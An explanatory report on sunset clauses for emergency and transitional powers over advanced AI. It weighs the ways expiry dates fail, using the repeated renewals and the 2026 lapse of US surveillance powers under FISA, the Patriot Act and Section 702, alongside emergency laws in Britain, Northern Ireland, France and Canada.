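# Sunset clauses on emergency and transitional powers over advanced AI

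## What is a sunset clause, and why attach one to powers over AI?

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date, or at a set event, unless someone renews it. Most legislation stays in force until a legislature repeals it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, find sunset clauses in tax law, financial regulation and bioethics, but most of all in counter-terrorism and pandemic laws. Laws of that kind create emergency powers, which suspend or exceed ordinary legal limits because of a declared danger. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed sunset clauses for the exceptional powers that a government or an international project might assume over the most advanced AI systems. They fear that powers taken for the length of a crisis will remain after it ends.

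Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) traces sunset clauses to Plato's *Laws* and to the Roman Republic, where the Senate's authority to raise special taxes and call up troops was temporary. English statutes carried expiry dates by 1500. From 1689 Parliament passed a series of acts suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention before a court), each with an end date, and up to 1777 they lasted five months on average. Thomas Jefferson thought every law naturally expires after 19 years, which he took to be the length of a generation. The US Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, lapsed on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, so his successor, Jefferson, never held the power.

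### What a sunset clause is not

A review clause requires someone to examine how a law is working, but the law stays in force whatever they find unless the drafters have tied a consequence to the finding. Legislatures often combine review clauses with sunset clauses. The British Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year sunset, and every six months members of Parliament also debated whether its temporary provisions should continue. If they had voted no, ministers would have had 21 days to end those provisions.

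A sunset clause takes authority away from whoever holds it, whereas a term limit removes the person and leaves the office's authority in place. If a term limit requires the director of an international AI project to step down after four years, the next director inherits the same authority.

Repeal is the mechanism most similar to a sunset clause, and a legislature that can repeal a law does not strictly need a sunset clause to end it. But the clause requires supporters of a power to build a majority to keep it, instead of leaving opponents to build one to end it. A sunset clause in an ordinary statute is itself ordinary law, so a later majority can delete it before the expiry date.

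### The default rule

The default rule determines whether a power ends or continues if nobody acts. Suppose a legislature with two chambers gives a minister the power to order any company to stop training an AI model (training is the long computation that produces a model from data). Under one draft of the law, the power ends after two years unless both chambers vote to renew it, while under the other it continues past that date unless both chambers vote to revoke it.

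If both chambers want to keep the power, or both want to end it, the result is the same under either draft. The wording matters when the chambers disagree, or when they never vote because an election has intervened or a leader has kept the matter off the agenda. The minister then loses the power under the "ends unless renewed" draft but keeps it under the "continues unless revoked" draft. Disagreement and delay may well be the usual case with a technology as contested as AI.

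Letting the power expire by default also has a drawback. A deadlock over renewal could end the minister's power during a real emergency, and a company could restart a halted training run the next morning.

Under a tacit extension, a power continues after its expiry date unless someone objects. A statute that reads "expires unless renewed" can still allow this, depending on how the renewal is passed. Molloy and colleagues describe two ways a minister's renewal order can pass through the British Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the order. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law after a fixed period unless either House objects.

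The end point can also be a condition instead of a date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, proposes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. A condition like this fits the purpose of the pause better than a date, but nobody can say when it will be met, and a government that prefers the pause can be slow to set up the regulator.

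### Who may renew

Legislatures often keep the power to renew for themselves. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 required a resolution of both Houses to extend its investigative powers. The Scottish Parliament also capped extensions in its 2020 pandemic law. Prospect reports that members could extend the law twice, by six months each time, up to a limit of 18 months. Once such a limit is reached, supporters of the power have to pass a new law and argue for it from the beginning.

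A legislature can also let the holder of a power, meaning the person, government or body that exercises it, decide whether the power continues. The Coronavirus Act let ministers move the expiry dates of its provisions earlier or later by regulation. The decision could instead go to outsiders, such as a court that hears evidence on whether the danger persists or, in an international project, the states that do not run it, which could vote on whether it continues. These outsiders would depend on the holder for much of their information, and more so the more secret the AI work was.

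### Five ways in which a date can fail

The date can arrive, or come near, and the power can carry on all the same. It happens in five ways.

- Renewal is a formal decision to continue a power past its expiry date. The legislature votes the minister another two years and may do so again, as Congress did repeatedly with surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, its counter-terrorism law of 2001.
- Conversion is the re-enactment of a temporary power as permanent law. Supporters may attempt it long before the deadline. Congress passed the first Bush tax cut in 2001 with an end date in 2010, and the Republican-led House of Representatives later voted to make one part of it, the repeal of the estate tax, permanent.
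- Substitution is the use of a different legal authority to keep doing what an expired power allowed. A minister who can no longer halt a training run might get the same result by restricting a data centre's electricity under an energy law.
- Continuation under a savings clause keeps alive what the holder began in time. A savings clause is a provision that lets activity begun before the expiry date continue after it. It has innocent uses, since few people want a half-finished court case to collapse overnight. But if the minister signs fifty halt orders on the last day and they stay valid indefinitely, little has expired.
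- Open disregard means that the holder goes on using the power with no legal cover. What matters then is whether courts, officials, soldiers or rival states can make the holder stop.

Renewal is the hardest of the five to judge, because the danger may still be there and continuing the power may be right. The legal scholar John Finn, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, argues that sunset clauses should be judged by whether they produce the information and deliberation they are meant to produce, not by how many powers expire. That is a fair standard for a law whose main risk is that it works badly. It fits less well where the main risk is permanence, as with the larger powers over AI, because a power could be renewed indefinitely even if a well-informed debate preceded every renewal.

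A power can also have lasting effects after it expires on time. The Coronavirus Act widened the authorities' power to collect and keep personal data, and in many countries the police, and sometimes the army, took on new duties during the pandemic. Databases remain unless someone deletes them, staff look for further work, and officials and citizens get used to practices that once seemed extraordinary. In the invented case, the ministry might finish its two years with a register of every large cluster of AI chips, a trained inspectorate and perhaps copies of some models. It could no longer order a halt, but it would know where the large clusters were, and the next emergency law would be much easier to write.

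### Why anyone proposes temporary power over AI

Some of the powers under discussion extend what governments already do. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, for instance, describes a proposal by that campaign group and the Labour MP Alex Sobel to let a British minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The usual case for putting a time limit on emergency powers applies here, and AI itself may strengthen it. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI expands what an American president can do in practice with existing powers over emergencies, enforcement and national security, and also affects who controls their use. If so, powers that lawmakers thought tolerable when they granted them may allow a government to do more by the time they come up for renewal.

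The more ambitious proposals start from a forecast that AI will move quickly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly all of it. Some researchers expect this because AI systems that do AI research would drive a period of very fast progress, called an intelligence explosion. People would then face grave dangers while understanding their situation poorly, so many writers want to leave the largest questions until afterwards, above all who should govern superintelligence and what it should serve. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) describes this preference for waiting as widely held but questions it. Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown, just as a homeowner can buy insurance against lightning only before it strikes.

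Soares (2022) argues in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that whoever is in a position to end the acute danger from AI should do that first and make no lasting decisions about the future until it is over. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, he says, humanity can take as long as it needs to decide. He acknowledges the objection that this would give a small group enormous control over everyone's fate, and he agrees that such a group must not decide how the future goes. His reassurance is mostly that people competent enough to get through the danger would probably also see why they should hand the decision on. That may be true of the researchers he knows, but it gives outsiders no way to hold the group to it.

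Somebody would have to be in charge until a lasting settlement is reached. A body that holds power for this limited period is a transitional authority, and critics doubt that the period would stay limited. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has himself proposed expiry dates for new institutions, explains the difficulty in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. If an intelligence explosion is fast and sustained, the project that builds superintelligence must decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. The labour of such systems could soon make up nearly the whole economy. At some point the board would determine what happens next in the world, and even giving power back would be its own choice.

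Leaders can also use a limited term to extend their power. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hypothetical world government whose leaders can initially secure their position for only ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years in power very likely, then use those twenty to secure forty more. They don't need to plan for permanent rule at the outset. The essay also describes a benign version, in which a one-month pause on AI development gives decision-makers enough time to see that they need another month. Outsiders might find it difficult to tell the two apart in the early stages.

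The "long reflection" is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before it does anything irreversible. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, disputes that safety and reflection can be separate stages. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and that whether to create one is exactly the kind of decision the reflection was supposed to consider. The proposed lengths make this problem worse. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects figures from its advocates that run from centuries to perhaps a million years, and even a few centuries would be too long to call such a government interim.

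Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that such an authority is likely. They point out that no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, and they see no obvious path to one from AGI developed in liberal democracies. They also think a long reflection would require illiberal controls, because growth of 3% a year makes an economy roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, and a society that wanted to reflect before such change would have to block it. If they are right, the most sweeping transitional authorities are less probable and less desirable than their proponents suppose, but the question of how to end national emergency powers over AI would remain.

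An expiry date is meant to reassure people who fear that whoever holds a power will keep it. It is offered as a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because its maker either can't break it or would be worse off for breaking it. If opposition parties, companies or rival states believe that a power will end, they have less reason to resist its creation. Molloy and colleagues report that lawmakers have long used sunset clauses this way, as the "spoonful of sugar" that gets a contentious bill through parliament.

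However, a sunset clause makes a power easier to pass whether or not the power later ends. Molloy (2021) argues in *Approach with Caution* that without effective review, a sunset clause can ease the transfer of emergency powers to a government and still fail to stop those powers from becoming normal. Opponents who would have fought an open-ended power let one with an end date through, and if that date is pushed back, they have given up their resistance for nothing. Opponents of a surveillance law can try again at the next election, but a rival state that stood aside for two years while one project built superintelligence might not get a second chance.

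## What became of the expiring surveillance powers of the Patriot Act and Section 702?

Congress has put expiry dates on some of its most disputed surveillance powers since 2001, and by the end of 2026 it had extended those dates sixteen times. The powers all fall under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress passed after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. FISA created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government. To wiretap someone, officials originally had to show the court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

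### The Patriot Act powers, 2001 to 2020

Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the House passed the Patriot Act by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Sixteen of its surveillance sections were set to expire on 31 December 2005. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent, including a rule that let officials use FISA wiretaps when foreign intelligence was only "a significant purpose" of an investigation.

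Congress kept an expiry date on the other two powers and on a third that it had added in 2004. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains what each one allowed.

- Roving wiretaps let agents follow a target who kept changing phones. Until 2001 a FISA order could compel help only from a phone company or landlord that the order named. Under the Patriot Act, the court could direct unnamed "other persons" to help if the target's behaviour might prevent agents from identifying them in advance.
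- The business records power, known as Section 215, let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing" for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Previously it could demand records from only four kinds of business (carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms), and it needed specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power.
- The "lone wolf" rule let the government target a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without evidence of a link to any foreign group. FBI agents had wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui in August 2001, but the bureau concluded that it could not show such a link.

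The 2006 law passed after three months of brinkmanship. The House approved it in December 2005, but two days later its Senate supporters failed to end debate. That morning the *New York Times* had revealed that the Bush administration was wiretapping without court orders. Congress postponed the powers' expiry twice, by about five weeks each time, and the senators holding out won some further safeguards. Companies gained a procedure for challenging a Section 215 order in court, and the FBI had to give facts showing that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. The FBI also had to tell the court, normally within ten days, when a roving wiretap moved to a new phone or place.

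Congress extended the three powers four more times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them. It renewed the lone wolf rule six times after the Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that no investigation had yet relied on it.

Those four debates also took place while the public did not know about the most important use of Section 215. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had used court orders under that section to collect bulk records of whom Americans telephoned, when, and for how long. The government argued that practically all such records were "relevant" because terrorists' contacts might be among them. Congress had added that word as a safeguard, but it became the legal basis for mass collection. Finn argues that expiry dates are supposed to produce informed debate, but secrecy prevented that here.

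Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the programme in the summer of 2013. Senate leaders wanted to extend the next deadline, 1 June 2015, without changing the law, but they lacked the votes and all three powers lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived them until December 2019 but ended bulk collection under Section 215. Each request now had to start from a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. In terrorism cases the NSA could still collect the records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts, but the records stayed with the phone companies until the NSA requested them.

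Congress extended the powers by three months in late 2019. In March 2020 the House passed a renewal that would have abolished the call records programme, but the Senate did not finish its work before the powers expired on 15 March. GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set to Resume Debate on FISA* (2020) reported that they lapsed partly because lawmakers were occupied with the coronavirus. Savage's *House Departs Without Vote to Extend Expired F.B.I. Spy Tools* (2020) reported that House Democrats left Washington later that month without taking up a Senate bill to revive the powers temporarily. The Senate passed an amended renewal in May by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, the House asked for negotiations with the Senate, and the bill went no further.

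This is the closest case in the record to a real expiry. The law on business records went back to its text of 25 October 2001, which covered four kinds of business and set a stricter standard of proof. New wiretap orders could no longer direct unnamed persons to help. But the savings clause (usually called a grandfather clause in the US) preserves all three powers for any investigation that began, or offence that took place, before the expiry date. Liu gives the example of a foreigner who was engaged in terrorism before March 2020. The government can still treat him as a lone wolf in an application it makes years later. The clause has no end date, although it covers a smaller share of cases each year.

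The government may also have had less to lose from expiry in 2020 than in 2015. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive, and by 2019 newspapers were reporting that it might close the programme. The lasting expiry in 2020 is therefore weak evidence that a sunset date can end a power that a government badly wants to keep.

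### Section 702, 2008 to 2024

Section 702 allows the NSA and other agencies to collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces it to a programme that the *New York Times* exposed in 2005. The Bush administration had run that programme outside FISA because it found the statute's procedures too burdensome. After the exposure, the administration sought approval from the surveillance court, which agreed in January 2007 but a few months later insisted on judging each target itself. The administration then asked Congress to change the law, and in August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a 180-day stopgap that expired in February 2008. That July, Congress replaced it with Section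 702, which was set to expire at the end of 2012.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in the United States, that person's side of the exchange also enters the database, and the FBI can then search for them by name or email address without a warrant. Nearly every renewal fight has been about those searches, and few members of Congress object to spying on the foreign targets.

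In December 2012 Congress extended Section 702 for five years without changing it. Snowden's disclosures six months later covered Section 702 as well as the telephone records, but the section was not due to expire until the end of 2017. Congress postponed that deadline by 19 days and in January 2018 renewed the section for almost six years. This time it required written rules for searching the database and made the FBI get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. It also restricted "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that merely mentioned a target. The agency had suspended that practice in 2017 after reporting breaches of the court's rules.

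Congress used the annual defence bill to push the next deadline from the end of 2023 to April 2024. By then the court had published findings about the FBI that both parties disliked. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant rule, recalls that the court found in one opinion more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on people arrested in the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

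The act that passed in the early hours of 20 April 2024 tightened some rules and loosened others. FBI staff now needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching the database for an American, and from the deputy director before searching for a politician or journalist. Congress banned "abouts" collection completely. But it also let the agencies collect intelligence on drug trafficking, required more kinds of companies to cooperate, and allowed officials to use the database to vet foreigners travelling to the United States. To win over members of their own party, House leaders had cut the extension from five years to two, so the new expiry date was 20 April 2026.

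### The lapse of June 2026

The White House wanted to extend Section 702 for 18 months without changes. In the early hours of 17 April, House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year extension with modest reforms, then the 18-month version. Rebels in their own party defeated both. According to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), the House settled for a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m.

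On 29 April the House passed a renewal to 2029. It would have required an FBI lawyer to approve each search for an American and made deliberate misuse a crime, but it did not require a warrant. Republican leaders had also attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to satisfy their hardliners, and KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes the package as dead on arrival in the Senate. The Senate instead sent back a second stopgap, which moved the deadline to 12 June, and the House accepted it hours before the powers were due to expire.

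The dispute then spread to matters unrelated to surveillance. Trump announced that Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, would become acting director of national intelligence. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026) reports that Democrats said they would support no extension while that plan stood. Trump in turn tied his own support to an election bill. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's renewal, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198 and left for a recess. Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June.

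Some Republicans voted no because the bill lacked a warrant rule, but many of the votes against it came from members who would have renewed the section under a different intelligence chief. The result is therefore hard to read as a judgment that the power was no longer useful. Because the section would expire unless Congress renewed it, opponents could end it without agreeing on a reason.

### How collection outlived the law

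The expiry stopped very little, at least at first. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve collection for up to a year, but it never sees a list of targets. The government then sends directives ordering phone and internet companies to hand over the communications.

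The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the savings clause in the 2008 act keeps every order, authorisation and directive in force until its own expiry date, even after the section expires. The repealed rules still govern the collection, the court keeps its oversight, and companies that comply keep their legal protection. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that supports a warrant rule. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027, nine months after the law ended.

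In 2008, the surveillance court set a precedent for enforcing a directive after the law behind it had expired. A company had resisted a directive under the Protect America Act before that act expired. The court held that the act's savings clause preserved both the directive and the court's jurisdiction to enforce it. An appeals court upheld the result without discussing jurisdiction. Companies might still go to court over the 2026 lapse, but the surveillance court can order them to comply and hold them in contempt if they refuse.

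The Patriot Act's savings clause applies to investigations and offences that predate the law's expiry, whereas the one for Section 702 lets the whole programme continue, including the collection of messages written after the law expires. How long collection can continue depends on when the court last approved a certification. The government obtained its certifications five weeks before the April deadline, so collection could have continued for almost eleven months even if Congress had let the section lapse then.

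According to a WIRED report, *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, the court objected in March 2026 to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires, but it still approved another year of collection. The government's deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed in September without publication, so the public debate on renewal has continued without access to it.

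Officials had predicted serious harm from a lapse. In June the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quoted a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the authority would "significantly impair U.S. security". Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites a report in *The Intercept* that Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the foreign communications collected. His testimony shows that missing the June deadline disrupted collection much less than Congress had been told to expect, but it does not refute the warning, since the agencies have not yet lost the authority in practice.

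A week before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to urge the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to have the intelligence agencies find other ways to collect on the same targets and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would substitute executive authority for the lapsed power, returning to something like the arrangement of 2001, when the president relied on his own claimed authority.

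At the start of December 2026, Section 702 was still lapsed, but collection continued. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA had asked Congress to act by 9 December. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which was still under negotiation. The Congressional Research Service expects that if the certifications run out before Congress acts, the government will need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for most targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* mentions a new certification as another possibility, but it is hard to see what law would allow the court to approve one.

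### Renewals that changed the law and renewals that moved the date

The table gives each extension and the final votes in the House and then the Senate. Where an extension was part of a larger bill, the votes are on that bill.

| Passed | New expiry date | Added time | House; Senate | Changes to the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patriot Act powers** | | | | |
| Dec 2005 | 3 Feb 2006 | 5 weeks | No recorded votes | None |
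| Feb 2006 | 10 Mar 2006 | 5 weeks | Voice vote; 95–1 | None |
| Mar 2006 | 31 Dec 2009 | Nearly 4 years | 251–174; 89–10 | Relevance test, court challenges; 14 other sections made permanent |
| Dec 2009 (military budget) | 28 Feb 2010 | 2 months | 395–34; 88–10 | None |
| Feb 2010 | 28 Feb 2011 | 1 year | 315–97; voice vote | None |
| Feb 2011 | 27 May 2011 | 3 months | 279–143; 86–12 | None |
| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | 4 years | 250–153; 72–23 | None |
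| June 2015 (USA FREEDOM Act) | 15 Dec 2019 | 4½ years | 338–88; 67–32 | End of bulk collection |
| Nov 2019 (spending bill) | 15 Mar 2020 | 3 months | 231–192; 74–20 | None |
| **Section 702** | | | | |
| Dec 2012 | 31 Dec 2017 | 5 years | 301–118; 73–23 | None |
| Dec 2017 (spending bill) | 19 Jan 2018 | 19 days | 231–188; 66–32 | None |
| Jan 2018 | 31 Dec 2023 | Nearly 6 years | 256–164; 65–34 | Search rules, limits on "abouts" collection |
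| Dec 2023 (defence bill) | 19 Apr 2024 | 3½ months | 310–118; 87–13 | None |
| Apr 2024 | 20 Apr 2026 | 2 years | 273–147; 60–34 | Approval for FBI searches; wider collection |
| Apr 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 10 days | Senate by voice vote | None |
| Apr 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 6 weeks | House 261–111 | None |

Only four of the sixteen extensions changed the powers. Nine of the others lasted less than four months and mostly allowed more time for negotiation. The remaining three, in 2010, 2011 and 2012, were long extensions without changes, and all came before Snowden's disclosures. Since 2013 Congress has not extended any of these powers for a year or more without also amending them.

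Journalists, a leaker, the surveillance court and the agencies' own compliance reports, rather than the expiry dates, uncovered the abuses that led to reform. The expiry dates gave critics leverage, because supporters of a power needed their votes to renew it. In 2015 critics used that leverage to reach beyond the expiring powers, and the USA FREEDOM Act also barred bulk collection under two other authorities that had no expiry date. But the value of this leverage depends on when the expiry date falls. Section 215 came up for renewal two years after Snowden's disclosures and Section 702 more than four years after them, and the changes to Section 215 were much deeper.

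It is less certain whether the reforms worked. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But the approval rules that Congress enacted in 2024 were already internal FBI policy, so the statute can account for only part of the fall. No deadline has produced the warrant rule that critics have sought for almost two decades, and in April 2026 House leaders used their control of procedure to prevent another vote on it.

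Leaders can also weaken a deadline by putting the extension into a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did in 2009, 2017, 2019 and 2023. F-NEWS's *FISA 702* points out that members cannot amend the negotiated text of a defence bill on the floor, so anyone who opposes the surveillance has to vote against the whole military budget. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected in November 2026 to using that route again. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of Section 702, wanted it renewed quickly. His party had just won both chambers, and he urged Republicans to act before January, saying a Democratic Congress would pass "a very different 702".

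## How have expiry dates on emergency laws fared in other legislatures?

Parliaments in Northern Ireland, Britain and France made temporary security powers permanent after renewing them repeatedly. Canada's House of Commons voted against renewing two counter-terrorism powers at their first deadline, and most of Britain's pandemic law expired on the date Parliament had set. In each case the government needed the consent of a legislature that was somewhat independent of it, though only slightly so in Northern Ireland.

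### Temporary powers that lasted

The Special Powers Act became law in April 1922, less than a year after Northern Ireland's parliament first met. According to Moore's *Partition at 100* (2022), the Act was meant to restore order and introduced internment (imprisonment without trial), courts martial, flogging and executions. William Whitelaw, as minister for Northern Ireland, later told the British Parliament that the Northern Ireland parliament had renewed the Act every year until 1928, and then for five years. In 1933 it decided that the Act should stay in force until it determined otherwise (Hansard, *Special Powers Act*). This favoured the government, because the Act no longer expired unless parliament renewed it.

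The Ulster Unionist Party held a majority throughout the Northern Ireland parliament's fifty years. Moore reports that the authorities used the Act disproportionately against the nationalist minority, so the people most exposed to the powers never had the votes to stop a renewal. The British government suspended the parliament in 1972. Westminster repealed the Act a year later but replaced it with another emergency law.

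In November 1974 bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people. Within days the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act against the Provisional IRA, completing every stage in a single sitting. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. It initially lasted six months. Ní Cheallacháin recounts in *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers* that the IRA had declared a ceasefire by the first renewal in May 1975, but Parliament renewed the Act because violence might resume, as it did the following January. Deaths in the conflict had dropped significantly by 1977 and never returned to the levels of the early 1970s. Parliament kept renewing the powers anyway, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary Acts after 26 years, by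 which time the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely ended the conflict that had justified them.

The powers had also grown. They originally covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. In 1983, an official review by Lord Jellicoe concluded that it made "little sense" to have special measures against terrorism from only one source. He also thought the restriction made the laws look anti-Irish. Parliament then extended the powers to international terrorism. This made the law more consistent, but Ní Cheallacháin points out that nobody had shown that international terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

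In December 2001, ten months after the Terrorism Act took effect, Parliament created another temporary power, to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. It ran for 15 months and then needed yearly renewal. Britain's highest court ruled in 2004 that the detentions breached human rights, and in 2005 Parliament replaced them with control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. Parliament renewed those every year until December 2011, when a new government replaced them with a milder version with a five-year term. These changes resulted from a court ruling and a change of government rather than from the annual deadlines.

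France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of November 2015. Under a 1955 law, the government could maintain it for only 12 days without Parliament's approval. During the emergency, police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Parliament extended the emergency six times, for periods of between two and nearly seven months. On 14 July 2016, President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and a week later Parliament extended the emergency again.

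France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new counter-terrorism law made modified versions of its main powers part of ordinary law. Under the new law, home searches needed a judge's approval, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. Parliament set four of these powers to expire at the end of 2020, later postponed that date by seven months, and made the powers permanent in July 2021.

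### Powers that ended

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 created two powers that were due to expire after about five years. In an investigative hearing, a judge could compel a reluctant witness to answer questions about terrorism. Preventive arrest let police detain someone without charge to stop a suspected attack. By early 2007 the police had made no preventive arrests. A judge had ordered one investigative hearing, during the trial over the 1985 Air India bombing, but it never took place.

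The Conservative minority government, in office since 2006, asked to extend both powers for three more years. A Commons subcommittee had recommended keeping them, but the opposition parties voted against the motion, including the Liberals, who had passed the Act when they were in government. The motion failed on 27 February 2007 by 159 votes to 124, and the powers expired on 1 March, according to Prospect.

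The powers came back six years later. By then the Conservatives had a majority, and the Liberals supported them. The House of Commons passed the bill in April 2013, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police announced arrests over a plot to derail a train. The new law had another five-year sunset clause. In 2019 Parliament repealed investigative hearings but kept preventive arrest, with stricter conditions and a new expiry date. None of the five failures fits this case exactly. Conversion is the closest, but the powers lapsed for six years and the new law was also temporary.

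Britain let one counter-terrorism power lapse as well. The Terrorism Act 2006 raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, but the higher limit expired after a year unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it four times, the last time for only six months, and a new coalition government let it expire in January 2011. Police had not held anyone beyond 14 days since 2007. The government also drafted emergency bills in case it later wanted to restore the 28-day limit.

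Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended on schedule or early. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022), ministers ended twenty early, and most of the rest expired at the two-year limit on 24 March 2022. The government extended five for up to six months. One dealt with sick pay in Northern Ireland, and the other four covered the gap until new laws took effect. Parliament made remote court hearings permanent. It also extended a rule that let coroners hold inquests into COVID-19 deaths without a jury by two years, and allowed a minister to extend it further. A savings clause allowed nurses and social workers on the emergency registers to keep working until September 2022.

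But the strictest pandemic rules did not depend on this Act. *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) points out that most of the restrictions people experienced came from regulations under a 1984 public health law, which has no expiry date. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* lists other uses of the Act, such as creating the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, and postponing local elections. The government could also have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse after 30 days. A government with several laws to choose from can put its most important measures under the one with the weakest time limit, so those measures can continue even if every expiry date works as intended.

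The Act did supply the Scottish government's lockdown powers, and the outcome in Scotland was different. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus provisions extended* records that ministers kept five provisions for another six months, including the power to make public health regulations, and proposed adopting them for the longer term in a new bill. The Scottish Parliament passed that bill in June 2022.

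Scotland's own pandemic laws could be renewed only up to a total of 18 months, but some provisions lasted 30. The limit arrived in September 2021, and the Scottish Parliament passed a new Act that continued many of the provisions to March 2022. rightsnet (2021), a welfare rights news service, lists longer notice periods for eviction, a higher debt threshold for bankruptcy and remote court hearings among them. Ministers later extended the remaining provisions to September 2022 by regulation, according to the Scottish Government's *Coronavirus Acts* (2022). The cap did oblige ministers to bring in a new bill. However, many of these provisions protected tenants and debtors, so the case is weak evidence of how a cap would work on a power to detain people.

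| Power | First term | Renewals | Total duration | Outcome | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Powers Act, Northern Ireland, 1922 | 1 year | About six, the last for 5 years | 51 years | Indefinite from 1933, repealed in 1973 | Renewal, conversion |
| Prevention of Terrorism Act, Britain, 1974 | 6 months | At least yearly, with new Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989 | 26 years | Permanent law in 2000 | Renewal, conversion |
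| Control orders, Britain, 2005 | 1 year | Six | Nearly 7 years | Milder orders with a 5-year term | Renewal |
| State of emergency, France, 2015 | 12 days | Six | Nearly 2 years | Main powers in ordinary law from 2017, permanent from 2021 | Renewal, conversion |
| Investigative hearings and preventive arrest, Canada, 2001 | About 5 years | None | About 5 years | Voted down in 2007, re-enacted in 2013 | None until 2013 |
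| 28-day detention, Britain, 2006 | 1 year | Four | 4½ years | Lapsed in 2011 | Renewal |
| Coronavirus Act, Britain, 2020 | 2 years | One, for five provisions | 2 to 2½ years | Most provisions ended on or before the date | Conversion of a few provisions |
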